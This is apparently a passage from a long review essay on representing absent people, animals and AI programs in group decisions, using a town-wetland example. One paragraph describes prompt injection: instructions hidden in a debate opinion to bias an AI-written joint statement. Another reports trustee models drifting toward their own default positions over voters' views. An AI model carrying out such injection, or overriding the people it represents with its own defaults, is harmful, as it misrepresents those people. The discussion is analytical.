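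In this test the models knew how the volunteers described themselves but had seen none of their choices. They were predicting what people of a certain kind would choose, which is a better basis for estimating a group's wishes than for voting for one person. Gudiño-Rosero found that the choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how often the whole group chose each proposal. Adding predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%.

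Individual errors do little harm to such an estimate if they fall equally on both sides, but they may fall more on one side. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than people without a degree. Suppose that 60% of absent residents want seasonal flooding. A program that is right about 75% of the people on each side will count 55% in favour and get the winner right. A program that is right about 90% of the opponents but only 60% of the supporters is nearly as accurate overall, at 72%, but it will count 40% in favour and reverse the result.

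Gudiño-Rosero also built digital twins of Swiss political parties. Each twin had one language-model program per lawmaker, which drew on that lawmaker's speeches, votes and documents from 2003 to 2023. The programs in each party discussed twelve proposals put to popular vote between 2024 and 2026 and wrote joint statements. The statements often covered more of the party's internal views than its official communications did, though mostly for left and centre parties.

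### Delegates that argue

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website, Habermolt, where delegates debate with each other while their users are away. Each delegate is a language model that interviews its user and keeps notes. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open debates and joins those for which its notes seem sufficient. It writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose a statement for the whole group to adopt, and ranks all the proposed statements. The website picks the winner by the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs and can resolve circular majorities. By May 2026, the website had hosted 140 debates, with 159 delegates and 2,404 opinions.

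Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same. Similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions that delegates wrote from their notes alone and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive.

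The comparison of averages is fairly weak evidence, because only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and people who complete such an interview may have unusual views. The 36 identical openings are stronger evidence, because even users who agreed with each other would word their opinions differently. Where the notes offered no guidance on the topic, the opinions probably came from the language model.

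Users can correct anything a delegate writes, and a weekly email shows them the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 users with a delegate on the website had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the similarity of the opinions suggests that many had not checked them. A correction changes only what the delegate writes in future, so similar mistakes in earlier debates remain until the user finds and corrects them.

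Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a joint statement, using two other language models as judges. The website's own method produced the statements that best represented the participants, but they scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but represented the participants somewhat less well. Any group faces this trade-off. Most residents would accept "the town should look after its wetland", but far fewer would accept a date for closing the northern sluice.

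Delegates that read each other's arguments are also open to fraud. Someone can hide instructions to the language model in an opinion so that the joint statement favours their side. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks on AI-written consensus statements and found that their success depended on the balance of opinion and the rhetoric used.

### Delegates as trustees

Designers can also tell a language model to act as a trustee instead of a delegate. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two approaches with 100 invented American voters, whose life stories GPT-4o had written. As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how well the voter would fare after a yes and after a no in each of six five-year periods, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then combined the six scores for each answer:

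U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

u₀ is the score for the first five years, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each period relative to the one before it. The trustee votes for the answer with the higher total. Suppose draining the wetland would give a resident a score of 70 in the first period and 40 in each later one, while leaving it alone would give 50 in every period. Draining wins by about 109 to 98 if α is 0.5, but leaving it alone wins by 300 to 270 if α is 1.

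Fulay and colleagues also recorded each model's default, the answer it gives without any voter's story. On contested policies, GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63% of the time when it acted as a delegate and 83% when it acted as a trustee that gave heavy weight to the long term. The match rate for the other three models rose by 11 to 15 points. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Republican and poorer voters accounted for much of the change, as these averages for the four models show.

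| Invented voters | Delegate's votes matching the default | Trustee's votes matching the default |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On five topics where experts largely agree, including vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food, trustees mostly voted with the experts more often than delegates did. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

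Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off between better-informed votes and more bias, but their results may show only one effect. On all five expert topics, every model's default view already matched the experts'. The trustees may have voted better because they thought harder about each voter's future, or only because they drifted towards the default. A test on questions where the default is wrong would separate these explanations. The voters were also invented, so nobody could say whether a trustee had served them well.

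### When to send a delegate

A delegate needs information, and giving it takes effort. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, treat this as a game between two members of a team. Each wants some value θ, such as a water level, and tells a program as much about it as seems worthwhile. On average, the program then reports

θ′ = λθ + (1 − λ)μ

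where μ is its starting guess, based on what people in general want, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the member tells it more. The team adopts the average of the two reports. Each member's loss is the squared distance between the decision and θ, plus the effort of informing the program.

Suppose the starting guess is the usual water level, set at 0, and informing a program up to λ takes effort −ln(1 − λ), as in the paper's simulations. If two residents both want a level of 3, each stops at λ = 2/3 because the other's program is also raising the level, which ends up at 2 instead of 3. If one wants 3 and the other −3, each tells their program much more, up to λ = 8/9, to keep the other from winning. The level ends up at 0, as it would have if they had met in person or if neither had told their program anything.

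Sending programs is more worthwhile when attending in person takes more effort. In this example, two residents who agree do better with programs if the effort of attending is above about 2.1 for each of them, and two who disagree do better if it is above about 2.2. Delegates are also more worthwhile when members want roughly what the program would guess anyway and when the program learns quickly. A member with ordinary wishes may even gain from other people's poor delegates. If one resident wants 0 and the other wants 3, meeting in person gives a level of 1.5, but programs give about 1.2, which is closer to what the first resident wants.

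Chen and colleagues find that nobody tells a program everything, which follows directly from their assumption that doing so would be infinitely burdensome. They also compare only the cases where both members send programs or both attend, so a resident deciding whether to skip a meeting that the neighbours will attend would need a different calculation.

### Patients who can no longer answer

According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the idea of using a computer to predict an incapacitated patient's choice goes back to 2007, and Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed it in 2014. Their patient preference predictor would use a large survey in which people describe themselves and say which treatments they would want in various situations. It would estimate a patient's choice from the answers of people with similar characteristics.

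Critics object that this does not respect the patient as an individual. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues from autonomy that a medical decision should reflect the patient's own values, not correlations in a population. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) tries to answer this objection with a language model fine-tuned on material from the patient, such as emails, health records, questionnaires and choices in games that force trade-offs. The paper describes a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state for months and left no instructions. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey might indicate that most women like her would not, while her own writing might indicate that she would.

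*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records often leave out what marginalised patients want. Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust and partly because of cultural differences. A program trained on those orders could mistake patients' fear that doctors will give up too soon for a wish to receive every possible treatment.

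*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presented the first working machine-learning predictor, which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its best average accuracy was 70.6%, about the same as relatives achieve. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who worked on it, had earlier called it too optimistic to expect a personalised predictor soon. Such accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how often the most common answer would be correct, since always giving that answer predicted preferences better than relatives did on every question about stroke treatment.

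In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply to their critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say they have not yet finished their own prototype. They are encouraged by a study in which language models built from interviews predicted people's attitudes about 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. For someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time, the model would be right about 68% of the time. *Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no predictor had entered clinical use 18 years after the original proposal.

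A patient who has lost capacity can't confirm a prediction of their wishes, and one who recovers may have changed. But researchers can test a predictor on people who can still answer, as they do when testing relatives' predictions. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested having the program draft a person's advance instructions while that person can still correct them. This seems the safest use of the technology, provided people read the draft more carefully than Habermolt's users read their delegates' opinions.

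### Agents that never speak

Every test of a delegate for people relies at some point on asking the people it represents. A duck has no past ballots and can't answer interview questions. In Chen and colleagues' formula, a duck's λ is 0, so its delegate would report only the starting guess. If the delegate is a language model, that guess comes from what humans have written about ducks.

In *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning*, Tran, Tirado Cortes and colleagues (2026) built a program that speaks as a koala about planning for bushfires. They wrote its instructions after interviewing experts, then showed it to 15 researchers who study how people use computers. Several participants found it hard to accept as a koala, partly because it had an American accent. Participants hesitated to talk to each other while it was speaking, so it dominated the discussion. They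 doubted that one koala could represent many animals and species, and asked where its claims came from and how to check them. Some suggested that a ranger speak instead.

This was a discussion among designers, with no planners present, and nobody tested whether the program was right about koalas. But the question about checking is serious, because a guess can sound like testimony when it is expressed fluently. A person who disagrees with a delegate's opinion can at least say so, even if few do.

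Human writing about animals also reflects human attitudes toward them. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 language models 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist, meaning that they discriminate by species, but only 34% as morally wrong. Newer models were not consistently more critical.

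Many people would not condemn the jacket either, so the 34% doesn't by itself show that the models are biased. The differences between animals are more worrying in a delegate. The models condemned 49% of statements about fur but 28% about meat, and 69% of statements about rabbits but 27% about sheep. This pattern matches Western custom much better than any difference in what the animals feel. In other tests, models often justified harm to farmed animals but refused to justify harm to other animals. A duck's delegate might therefore argue differently depending on whether someone had described the duck as wildlife or poultry.

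Jotautaitė and colleagues asked seven language models which of two sinking boats to save, one carrying humans and the other dogs or pigs. The models chose one human over several animals more often than people had in earlier studies. When the human and the animal had equal mental capacities, however, the models showed no preference for either species. If a town used the same model to represent both the resident and the duck, these tendencies could decide much of the dispute in advance.

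A delegate that learns from behaviour is more promising. Shah and colleagues' method needs only a record of which options an agent accepts and a description of each option. Ducks provide such a record by settling on some ponds and leaving others. A program could estimate how much depth, cover and distance from people matter to them, then predict whether they will use a field flooded to 20 centimetres. The town could flood the field to test the prediction. Such tests would work only for options that ducks can try, but they would show how often the delegate is right.

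A language model could take the same test as a would-be trustee, which is to predict the results of animal choice experiments. Researchers would have to use unpublished experiments, because the model may have been trained on published results. A model that did well could help a human trustee choose which water levels to try first. The trustee would still have to present the evidence to the town and answer questions about it.

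## Putting different minds on one scale

Even if the town knew exactly how much a duck likes each water level, it couldn't yet weigh the duck's gain against the resident's loss. Choice experiments, inverse reinforcement learning and software delegates all measure one agent at a time, and each measurement has its own units. In the wetland table, the resident's utilities run from 0 to 10 and the duck's from 0 to 4. The duck's could just as well run from 0 to 12, which would change the totals without changing its preferences.

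| | A: drain | B: flood seasonally | C: leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the original numbers | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Total with the duck's numbers tripled | 10 | 15 | 12 |

The town would drain the wetland in the first case and flood it seasonally in the second, though the cases differ only in an arbitrary choice of units. Adding a constant to all the duck's numbers would not change the result, because it would raise every total equally. So the town only has to decide how many of the resident's units one of the duck's units is worth. If that number is w, the totals are 10 for A, 6 + 3w for B and 4w for C. A wins if w is below 4/3, B wins if it is between 4/3 and 6, and C wins if it is above 6.

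### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities at all is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It concerns lotteries, such as a 30% chance of draining the wetland and a 70% chance of leaving it alone. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a version with three conditions:

- Each agent's preferences between lotteries, and the group's, follow the axioms of expected utility theory. They form a complete ranking without circles or sudden jumps, and mixing two lotteries with a third in equal proportions never reverses a preference between them.
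- If every agent finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, so does the group. If at least one of those agents strictly prefers p, the group does too.
- For each agent, there are two lotteries that matter to that agent and leave everyone else indifferent.

The group's utility for a lottery p must then be

V(p) = w₁v₁(p) + w₂v₂(p) + … + wₙvₙ(p) + c

where vᵢ(p) is agent i's expected utility, every weight wᵢ is positive, and c is a constant.

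The utilities in this formula come from choices between lotteries. The resident's 6 out of 10 for seasonal flooding means being indifferent between flooding for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of draining the wetland and a 40% chance of leaving it alone. The duck's 3 out of 4 means it is indifferent between flooding for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of leaving the wetland alone and a 25% chance of draining it. Nobody can ask a duck about such a gamble, so its utilities would have to come from other evidence.

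Any positive weights satisfy the theorem's conditions, so w could be a hundredth or a hundred. The weights also mean nothing until someone fixes the units of utility, because tripling the duck's utilities and dividing its weight by three leaves the group's ranking unchanged.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark doubted that the theorem is about welfare. Preferences between lotteries are only rankings. The squares of an agent's utilities would represent the same ranking (as long as none is negative), but a weighted sum of them would no longer give the group's ranking. We need a further argument to show that the utilities that do fit the weighted sum also measure how much good an option does. A cautious resident, for example, might choose flooding over a 60% chance of draining even if flooding gave far less than 60% of the benefit of draining.

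Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, propose a test of whether utilities share a unit. Suppose that giving any resident t more euros always raises that resident's utility by t. A utility difference of 5 then means the same for every resident, namely what five more euros are worth to that person. The good used as the unit doesn't have to be money or even a real commodity, as long as one can define "adding t units" without referring to anyone's preferences. A planner who relies on such a unit and otherwise keeps to Arrow's conditions has to add utilities up. But the same preferences may fit several units, and the resulting sums can rank the options differently. Relative utilitarianism, which gives every agent the same utility range, and Harsanyi's weighted sum differ only in the unit they use. Caradonna and Raines say that a shared unit does not establish that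 people feel the same, since five euros may matter much more to one resident than to another. For the resident and the duck, it is hard even to think of a good that could serve as the unit.

### Equal ranges

The simplest way to choose the weights is to score each agent's worst option 0 and its best option 1. The resident's utilities become 1, 0.6 and 0, and the duck's become 0, 0.75 and 1. The totals are 1 for A, 1.35 for B and 1 for C, so the town floods the wetland seasonally. In the original units, w is 2.5.

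Karni and Weymark derive this rule by adding an axiom to Harsanyi's. The axiom applies when two agents disagree about two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent. It says that the group must be indifferent if the two agents' preferences are equally strong. The strength of an agent's preference is the change in its probability of getting its best outcome instead of its worst that would matter as much to it. The choice between draining the wetland and leaving it alone is such a case, because the resident's best outcome is the duck's worst and vice versa, and the rule gives both options the same total.

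The axiom is a moral judgment, as Karni and Weymark acknowledge. They treat everyone as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". A resident who would be mildly disappointed if the wetland were not drained gets a full range of 0 to 1, and so does a duck that would lose its home if it were.

With equal ranges, an option that nobody would choose can also change the winner, as *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a small numerical example. Suppose someone adds a fourth wetland plan, a rubbish tip, which the resident rates at −20 and the duck rates at 0, the same as draining. The resident's range grows from 10 units to 30, so rescaling shrinks the differences between the resident's ratings of the other three plans.

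| | A: drain | B: flood seasonally | C: leave alone | D: rubbish tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 1 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Duck | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1.62 | 1.67 | 0 |

C now beats B, although nobody has changed their mind about either. A councillor who wanted the wetland left alone could get that result by putting the tip on the agenda. The town can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance. It could set them at the best and worst lives that a resident or a duck could have, but it would have to find out what those are.

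### Just noticeable differences

Another way to set the weights starts from the limits of perception. The psychologist Duncan Luce pointed out in 1956 that a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one grain of sugar and two, but still cares how much sugar is in the cup. A just noticeable difference is the smallest change that an agent can reliably detect, which in experiments typically means identifying it 75% of the time. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed that a just noticeable difference in pleasure should count the same for everyone. Argenziano and Gilboa derived his proposal from a single axiom in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018).

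In their model, each agent i has a utility function uᵢ and a threshold δᵢ. It prefers x to y only if uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) is greater than δᵢ. If the two utilities differ by δᵢ or less, it can't tell which is better. The group also has a utility function u₀ and a threshold δ₀. The Consistency axiom requires that when a change affects only one agent's share, the group prefers the change if and only if that agent does.

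The "only if" makes the group no more sensitive than the agent. Suppose the duck gets a little more grain. If the gain is just above the duck's threshold, it must also be above the group's, and if it is at or below the duck's threshold, the group must not care either. A gain of exactly one threshold for the duck therefore raises the group's utility by exactly δ₀. The same reasoning applies to the resident, so one noticeable step for the resident counts as much as one for the duck. Adding up the steps gives

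u₀(x) = c + Σ (δ₀/δᵢ) uᵢ(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is what agent i gets and c is a constant. The formula holds for allocations that are whole numbers of steps apart. In practice, the town would divide each agent's utilities by that agent's threshold and add up the results.

Suppose the resident's threshold is 0.5 and the duck's is 1. The resident's utilities become 20, 12 and 0, and the duck's stay at 0, 3 and 4. The totals are 20 for A, 15 for B and 4 for C, so the town drains the wetland.

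Argenziano and Gilboa argue that this rule matches common moral opinions. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres from the car park but a healthy one may not, so the reserved space should go to the disabled driver. An extra dollar a day is very noticeable to someone who is starving but not to someone who spends $500 a day, which supports progressive taxation.

The rule is less appealing when agents differ in how sharp their senses are, because an agent that can detect differences ten times smaller gets ten times the weight. If the duck's threshold were 0.1, its utilities would become 0, 30 and 40, and B would win with 42 points. A program that could detect a one-millimetre change in the water level might outweigh the resident and the duck together, even if it cared little about each millimetre.

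Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a human version, in which a wine connoisseur and a layperson share a fine bottle and an ordinary one. The connoisseur gets the fine bottle because he notices more differences, but perhaps he notices them only because he was rich enough to train his palate. They reply that the layperson could learn too, so the sum over many years might be higher if the layperson drank some of the good wine now. This reply helps with acquired tastes, but a duck can't learn to notice what its eyes and nerves can't detect.

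If the thresholds come from behaviour, dividing by them also gives less weight to agents that choose erratically, whatever the cause. In the model of noisy choice that inverse reinforcement learning uses, an agent picks the better option 75% of the time when β(u(x) − u(y)) equals the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, where β measures how steady the agent's choices are. Its threshold is therefore about 1.1/β, and dividing by the threshold amounts to multiplying by β. This is convenient, since behaviour reveals only the product of β and the utility difference. But a duck that chose less reliably between two ponds at dusk, only because it couldn't see them, would count for less every evening.

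The theorem also doesn't fit the wetland case well. It is about goods that a planner can give to one agent at a time, whereas a water level affects everybody. To apply it, the town would have to find private changes, such as extra grain, that are worth as much to the duck as a change of plan. The theorem also assumes that every agent can always become noticeably better or worse off, so nobody has a best or worst possible state.

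### Estimated welfare ranges

The third approach starts from those states. An agent's welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states it can be in, and several researchers have tried to estimate animals' ranges as fractions of a human's. If a duck's range is 0.3 of a human's, the town can score the duck from 0 to 0.3 and the resident from 0 to 1. The 0.3 is invented, and the table assumes for now that the three options cover each agent's whole range.

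| | A: drain | B: flood seasonally | C: leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident and one duck | 1 | 0.825 | 0.3 |
| Resident and five ducks | 1 | 1.725 | 1.5 |
| Resident and ten ducks | 1 | 2.85 | 3 |

One duck loses to the resident, five ducks get the compromise and ten ducks get the wetland left alone.

The most detailed estimates come from a project that the philosopher Bob Fischer led at the research organisation Rethink Priorities from 2021 to 2023. The project's *Welfare Range Estimates* assumes hedonism, the view that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and that equal amounts of welfare matter equally whoever has them. The researchers reasoned that these experiences may draw an animal's attention to what is good or bad, help it compare its options or help it learn. An animal with richer emotions, more complex concepts or more complex decisions might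 therefore have a wider range of feelings. The team searched the literature on 11 farmed species for more than 90 traits that could indicate such differences, including the ability to learn to stop doing something that no longer brings a reward. They combined the results in several models, then adjusted them for the probability that the species is sentient and for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than humans do.

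| Animal (human = 1) | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

The intervals are very wide. If ducks are like chickens, three ducks would be enough for C to win at the 95th percentile, while at the 5th percentile the town should drain the wetland even if 266 ducks live there.

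Rethink Priorities calls its welfare range estimates placeholders. Its researchers find it implausible that bees have wider ranges than salmon, but they kept the result because they knew no principled way to correct it. They scored each trait as simply present or absent, although many come in degrees. According to Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table*, researchers seldom have evidence that an animal lacks a trait, and many traits remain unknown for many species. The team counted missing data against the animals, which lowers the estimates, but they may still be too high if scientists rarely publish negative results. The team also built a model based on just noticeable differences but excluded it from the estimates because it needed extra assumptions.

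In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer states the main finding more cautiously than the table does, saying that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than human pain. The book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, presents its results as a proof of concept.

Budolfson and Spears, in *Quantifying Animal Well-being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, use a simpler formula. Economists already estimate people's well-being from their consumption, with a curve that makes each extra dollar worth less than the last. Budolfson and Spears do the same across species, with a physical proxy in place of consumption:

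W = Σ nᵢ^ψ × fᵢ × δᵢ

Here nᵢ is the proxy for animal i, such as its number of neurons, and the exponent ψ determines how quickly the capacity for welfare grows with that proxy. The term fᵢ is the animal's level of flourishing relative to what its species can achieve, and δᵢ is now the length of its life.

The result depends mostly on the exponent, ψ. *Monetizing Animal Welfare Impacts for Benefit–Cost Analysis* (Budolfson, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024) uses figures of about 61 million forebrain neurons for a chicken and 21 billion for a human, a ratio of 0.0029. If ψ is 1, a chicken's capacity is 0.0029 of a human's. If ψ is 0.5, it is 0.054, and an exponent of about 0.19 gives Rethink Priorities' median of 0.332. If ψ is 1 and ducks have the same capacity as chickens, it would take 184 ducks to stop the town from draining the wetland. Neuron counts are easy to look up, but Budolfson and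 Spears say that ψ rests partly on a value judgment, so the formula turns the disagreement into one about ψ without settling it.

Budolfson, Espinosa and colleagues also discuss asking people how many years of life as a given animal would be worth one more year of healthy human life. The answers may reflect affection for dogs, fear of swine flu or a preference for being human, and no respondent has experienced life as another animal.

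### How much of the range is at stake

Few decisions move an individual from one end of its welfare range to the other. Rethink Priorities illustrates this with hens. Suppose a hen's range is a tenth of a human's, and an average year in a small cage is half as bad as a hen's life can be, while a year in a cage-free barn is a quarter as bad. Moving her to the barn for a year then gains a quarter of the negative half of her range. If the positive and negative halves are equally large, that gain is worth 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 of a year of full health for a human.

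The same correction can reverse the result in the wetland. Losing the chance to build might move the resident through 5% of a human's range, and losing its home might move the duck through 50% of a duck's range. The resident's scores are then 0.05, 0.03 and 0, and one duck's are 0, 0.1125 and 0.15. A single duck is now enough for C to win, even though the duck's invented range is still 0.3, as it was when C lost. The town may therefore learn more by studying how badly draining the wetland would affect a duck than by refining its estimate of what a duck can feel.

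Comparisons between species also depend on whether welfare is measured over a lifetime or at a moment. Budolfson, Espinosa and colleagues point out that adding up welfare over whole lives gives little weight to species that live only a few years. Scaling each life to the species' normal lifespan would avoid this, but it would count a few weeks lost by a short-lived animal the same as many years lost by an elephant.

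*Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions* (Dusel and Wieck, 2025) reviews 73 publications on how to include animals' own welfare in policy evaluations. A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's welfare into one score for each policy. The approaches reviewed differ considerably in method and moral assumptions, and Dusel and Wieck found no government that uses such functions. Official studies of farm animal policies in the EU and the UK describe or count effects on the animals, but not on the same scale as the costs to farmers.

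The review also finds that nearly all the studies with worked numerical examples assume hedonism. Marc Fleurbaey and Christy Leppanen object that mental states matter a lot to humans but perhaps less to other species, so counting only mental states may favour humans. Rethink Priorities says that rejecting hedonism might lower its figures for animals by about two thirds, but not by much more, because pleasant and unpleasant experiences also matter a lot under most other theories of welfare.

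### Why the evidence runs out

In *Welfare comparisons within and across species* (2023), the philosopher Heather Browning imagines feeding crayfish to two otters, Paddy and Sneezy, and combining each otter's calls, heart rate and other reactions into a score. Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy 100. These scores don't show whether Paddy enjoys the meal twice as much or Sneezy enjoys it equally but shows it less.

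More measurements of the same kind don't help. Suppose Paddy's scores range from 15 in the worst conditions to 350 in the best, and Sneezy's from 2 to 180. If the otters have equal capacities for welfare, we can rescale their scores to the same range. Each is then a little over halfway up its own scale, so they enjoy the crayfish about equally. If equal reactions mean equal feelings, we can compare the raw scores instead. Paddy's pleasure is then twice Sneezy's, and the best moments of her life are also more pleasant than the best of his.

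Browning sets aside a stranger possibility, that an otter's signs of pleasure are really signs of distress. An animal that approached what it feared and avoided what it liked would be unlikely to survive. This is also a good reply to the idea that the ducks avoiding the new pond want hunger and danger, which an appeal to simplicity alone couldn't rule out. But evolution doesn't determine how strong a feeling must be to get an animal to move.

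Outside evidence can make one of the two assumptions more plausible. If two animals have similar brain structures for producing feelings and evolved to meet similar challenges, they are more likely to have similar capacities. If many unrelated indicators show a stronger response in one of them, the feelings themselves are more likely to differ. Both kinds of evidence are weaker the less alike the animals are. For example, tethering lowers stress hormones in bulls but raises them in pigs, and urinating in a new place is a sign of fear in rats but a way of marking territory in mice.

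Imagining oneself as each animal is not a reliable way to compare their welfare. Browning doubts that anyone can judge from introspection whether a lungfish in a tank is better off than a lion on the grass, and when two observers disagree, they have nothing further to check. Not every comparison is arbitrary. Comparing two ducks of the same species is much safer than comparing a duck with a resident, and a severe injury to one animal surely outweighs a mild annoyance to a similar one. But a figure such as 0.3 depends on an assumption that no measurement of the duck will confirm.

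### When a proxy is good enough

Suppose the town adopts a common scale anyway. It still can't observe welfare directly and has to measure something else, such as hormone levels or hours spent feeding. Hall and colleagues, who design automatic systems for sharing out things like electricity and road space, worked out when such a proxy ranks the options as the true costs would. Let Jᵢ(x) be agent i's true cost under option x and sᵢ(x) the measured proxy. Any weighted sum gives the same ranking with either one if

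sᵢ(x) = a × Jᵢ(x) + bᵢ

where a is positive and the same for everyone, and bᵢ may differ from agent to agent. When the range of possible outcomes is rich enough, no other proxy gives the same ranking for every choice of weights.

A duck whose readings are too low by the same amount under every option therefore causes no trouble, but one whose readings change only half as much as its welfare does is a problem, because this changes a for that duck alone. Browning says nobody can detect this difference between Paddy and Sneezy. Even if the proxy ranks the options correctly for each agent, it must also get the relative sizes of the gaps between them right.

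Decision rules that don't use sums need different kinds of accuracy. If the town wanted to make the worst-off agent as well off as possible, the proxy could distort the scale in any way that preserved the order, as long as the distortion was the same for everyone. But a constant error in one duck's readings, which wouldn't affect a choice based on sums, could make the wrong agent look worst off.

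A rougher proxy may be enough for a single decision. If the correct w in the wetland example is 2.5, the town would still choose B even if a proxy overstated the duck's stakes by a factor of up to 2.4 or understated them by up to 46%. A town with three options can check how large an error would change the winner before it pays for better measurements.

Hall and colleagues give the example of an operator who has to limit the output of rooftop solar panels. The operator knows how much power each household would lose but not how much each household would mind. Minimising the total loss of power is reasonable if the installations and tariffs are identical. If households differ in ways the operator can't check, the total loss of power is no longer a good measure of how much they would mind overall.

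### Very large ranges and copies

Adding up gains across agents becomes a problem when one agent gains enormously from everything. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more from any resource than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that conscious programs could make this a practical question, because they could have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. According to the *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, they might be far better than humans at turning resources into well-being, and people could create them much faster than humans can have children.

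One mind with a vast welfare range may outweigh all humans, or many minds with ordinary ranges may outweigh them collectively. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* criticises that paper for treating these as one problem. Simply adding up welfare treats the two cases alike, but other ways of setting the weights do not.

If the resident has an estimated range of 1 and ten ducks have estimated ranges of 0.3 each, C leads A by 3 to 1. Suppose a builder then runs a program that has a range of 0.01 and benefits only if the town drains the wetland (A). One copy does not change the result, but 201 copies bring A to 3.01, and A wins. A single program with a range of 2.01 would have the same effect.

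Scaling every agent from 0 to 1 would keep the single large program from dominating, because it could never count for more than one resident. But it would also make it easier to win by copying. Each copy would get a full range however little it could feel, so A would need only ten copies to beat C by 11 to 10. Counting just noticeable differences is vulnerable to both tactics, since a programmer might lower the program's threshold as well as copy it.

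The town could refuse to count agents created after it announces the decision. This is stricter than Moret's rule, which gives newcomers a say in later decisions. A cut-off date would remove the incentive to make copies for a particular vote, but it would not settle what to do about copies that already exist or that people run for other reasons.

### What counts as one agent

The town needs to know how many agents there are before it can give each one a weight. Ducks are easy to count, and Rethink Priorities was not convinced by proposals that a single animal might contain several subjects of experience. For programs, there is no agreed answer to how many agents there are.

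*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) counts each running instance of a system as a separate subject, which gives the builder 201 agents. It allows that instances which share information might form a larger whole, and that a major update might create a new subject. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen instances of Anthropic's model Claude are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. By that principle, 201 copies that all believe the same things and want the wetland drained could be a single agent. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) cites a similar criterion, coherence in what a system desires or values, for AI systems that might have moral claims, but adds that one language model might host several minds of different kinds.

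The two ways of counting suit different purposes. If the town wants to know what the programs prefer, the second copy's report adds nothing to the first, just as a dozen baboons may make only two or three independent decisions between them. But if each copy can suffer, 201 copies in pain are surely worse than one, even if they agree about everything. A town that adds up welfare has to count experiences, and two copies with identical desires still have two experiences. The builder could also easily exploit a count of distinct bundles of desires by giving each copy a slightly different favourite colour.

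*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes avoiding the problem by counting the basic computations that all the relevant systems perform, instead of counting individuals. A builder would then gain nothing by splitting one program into many. But someone would still have to say how much welfare a given number of computations amounts to, and a wasteful program would count for more than an efficient one that had the same feelings.

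The ducks raise a milder version of the problem. Budolfson, Espinosa and colleagues note that policies often change how many animals exist, and that welfare economics has no accepted way to value an additional life. If the town leaves the wetland alone, more ducks will hatch there next year. Counting them adds to the total for C as long as their lives are good, so a large enough flock could outweigh any number of residents without any duck being better off. Counting only the ducks alive today avoids this but ignores most of the animals the decision will affect.

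## Rules that avoid comparing minds

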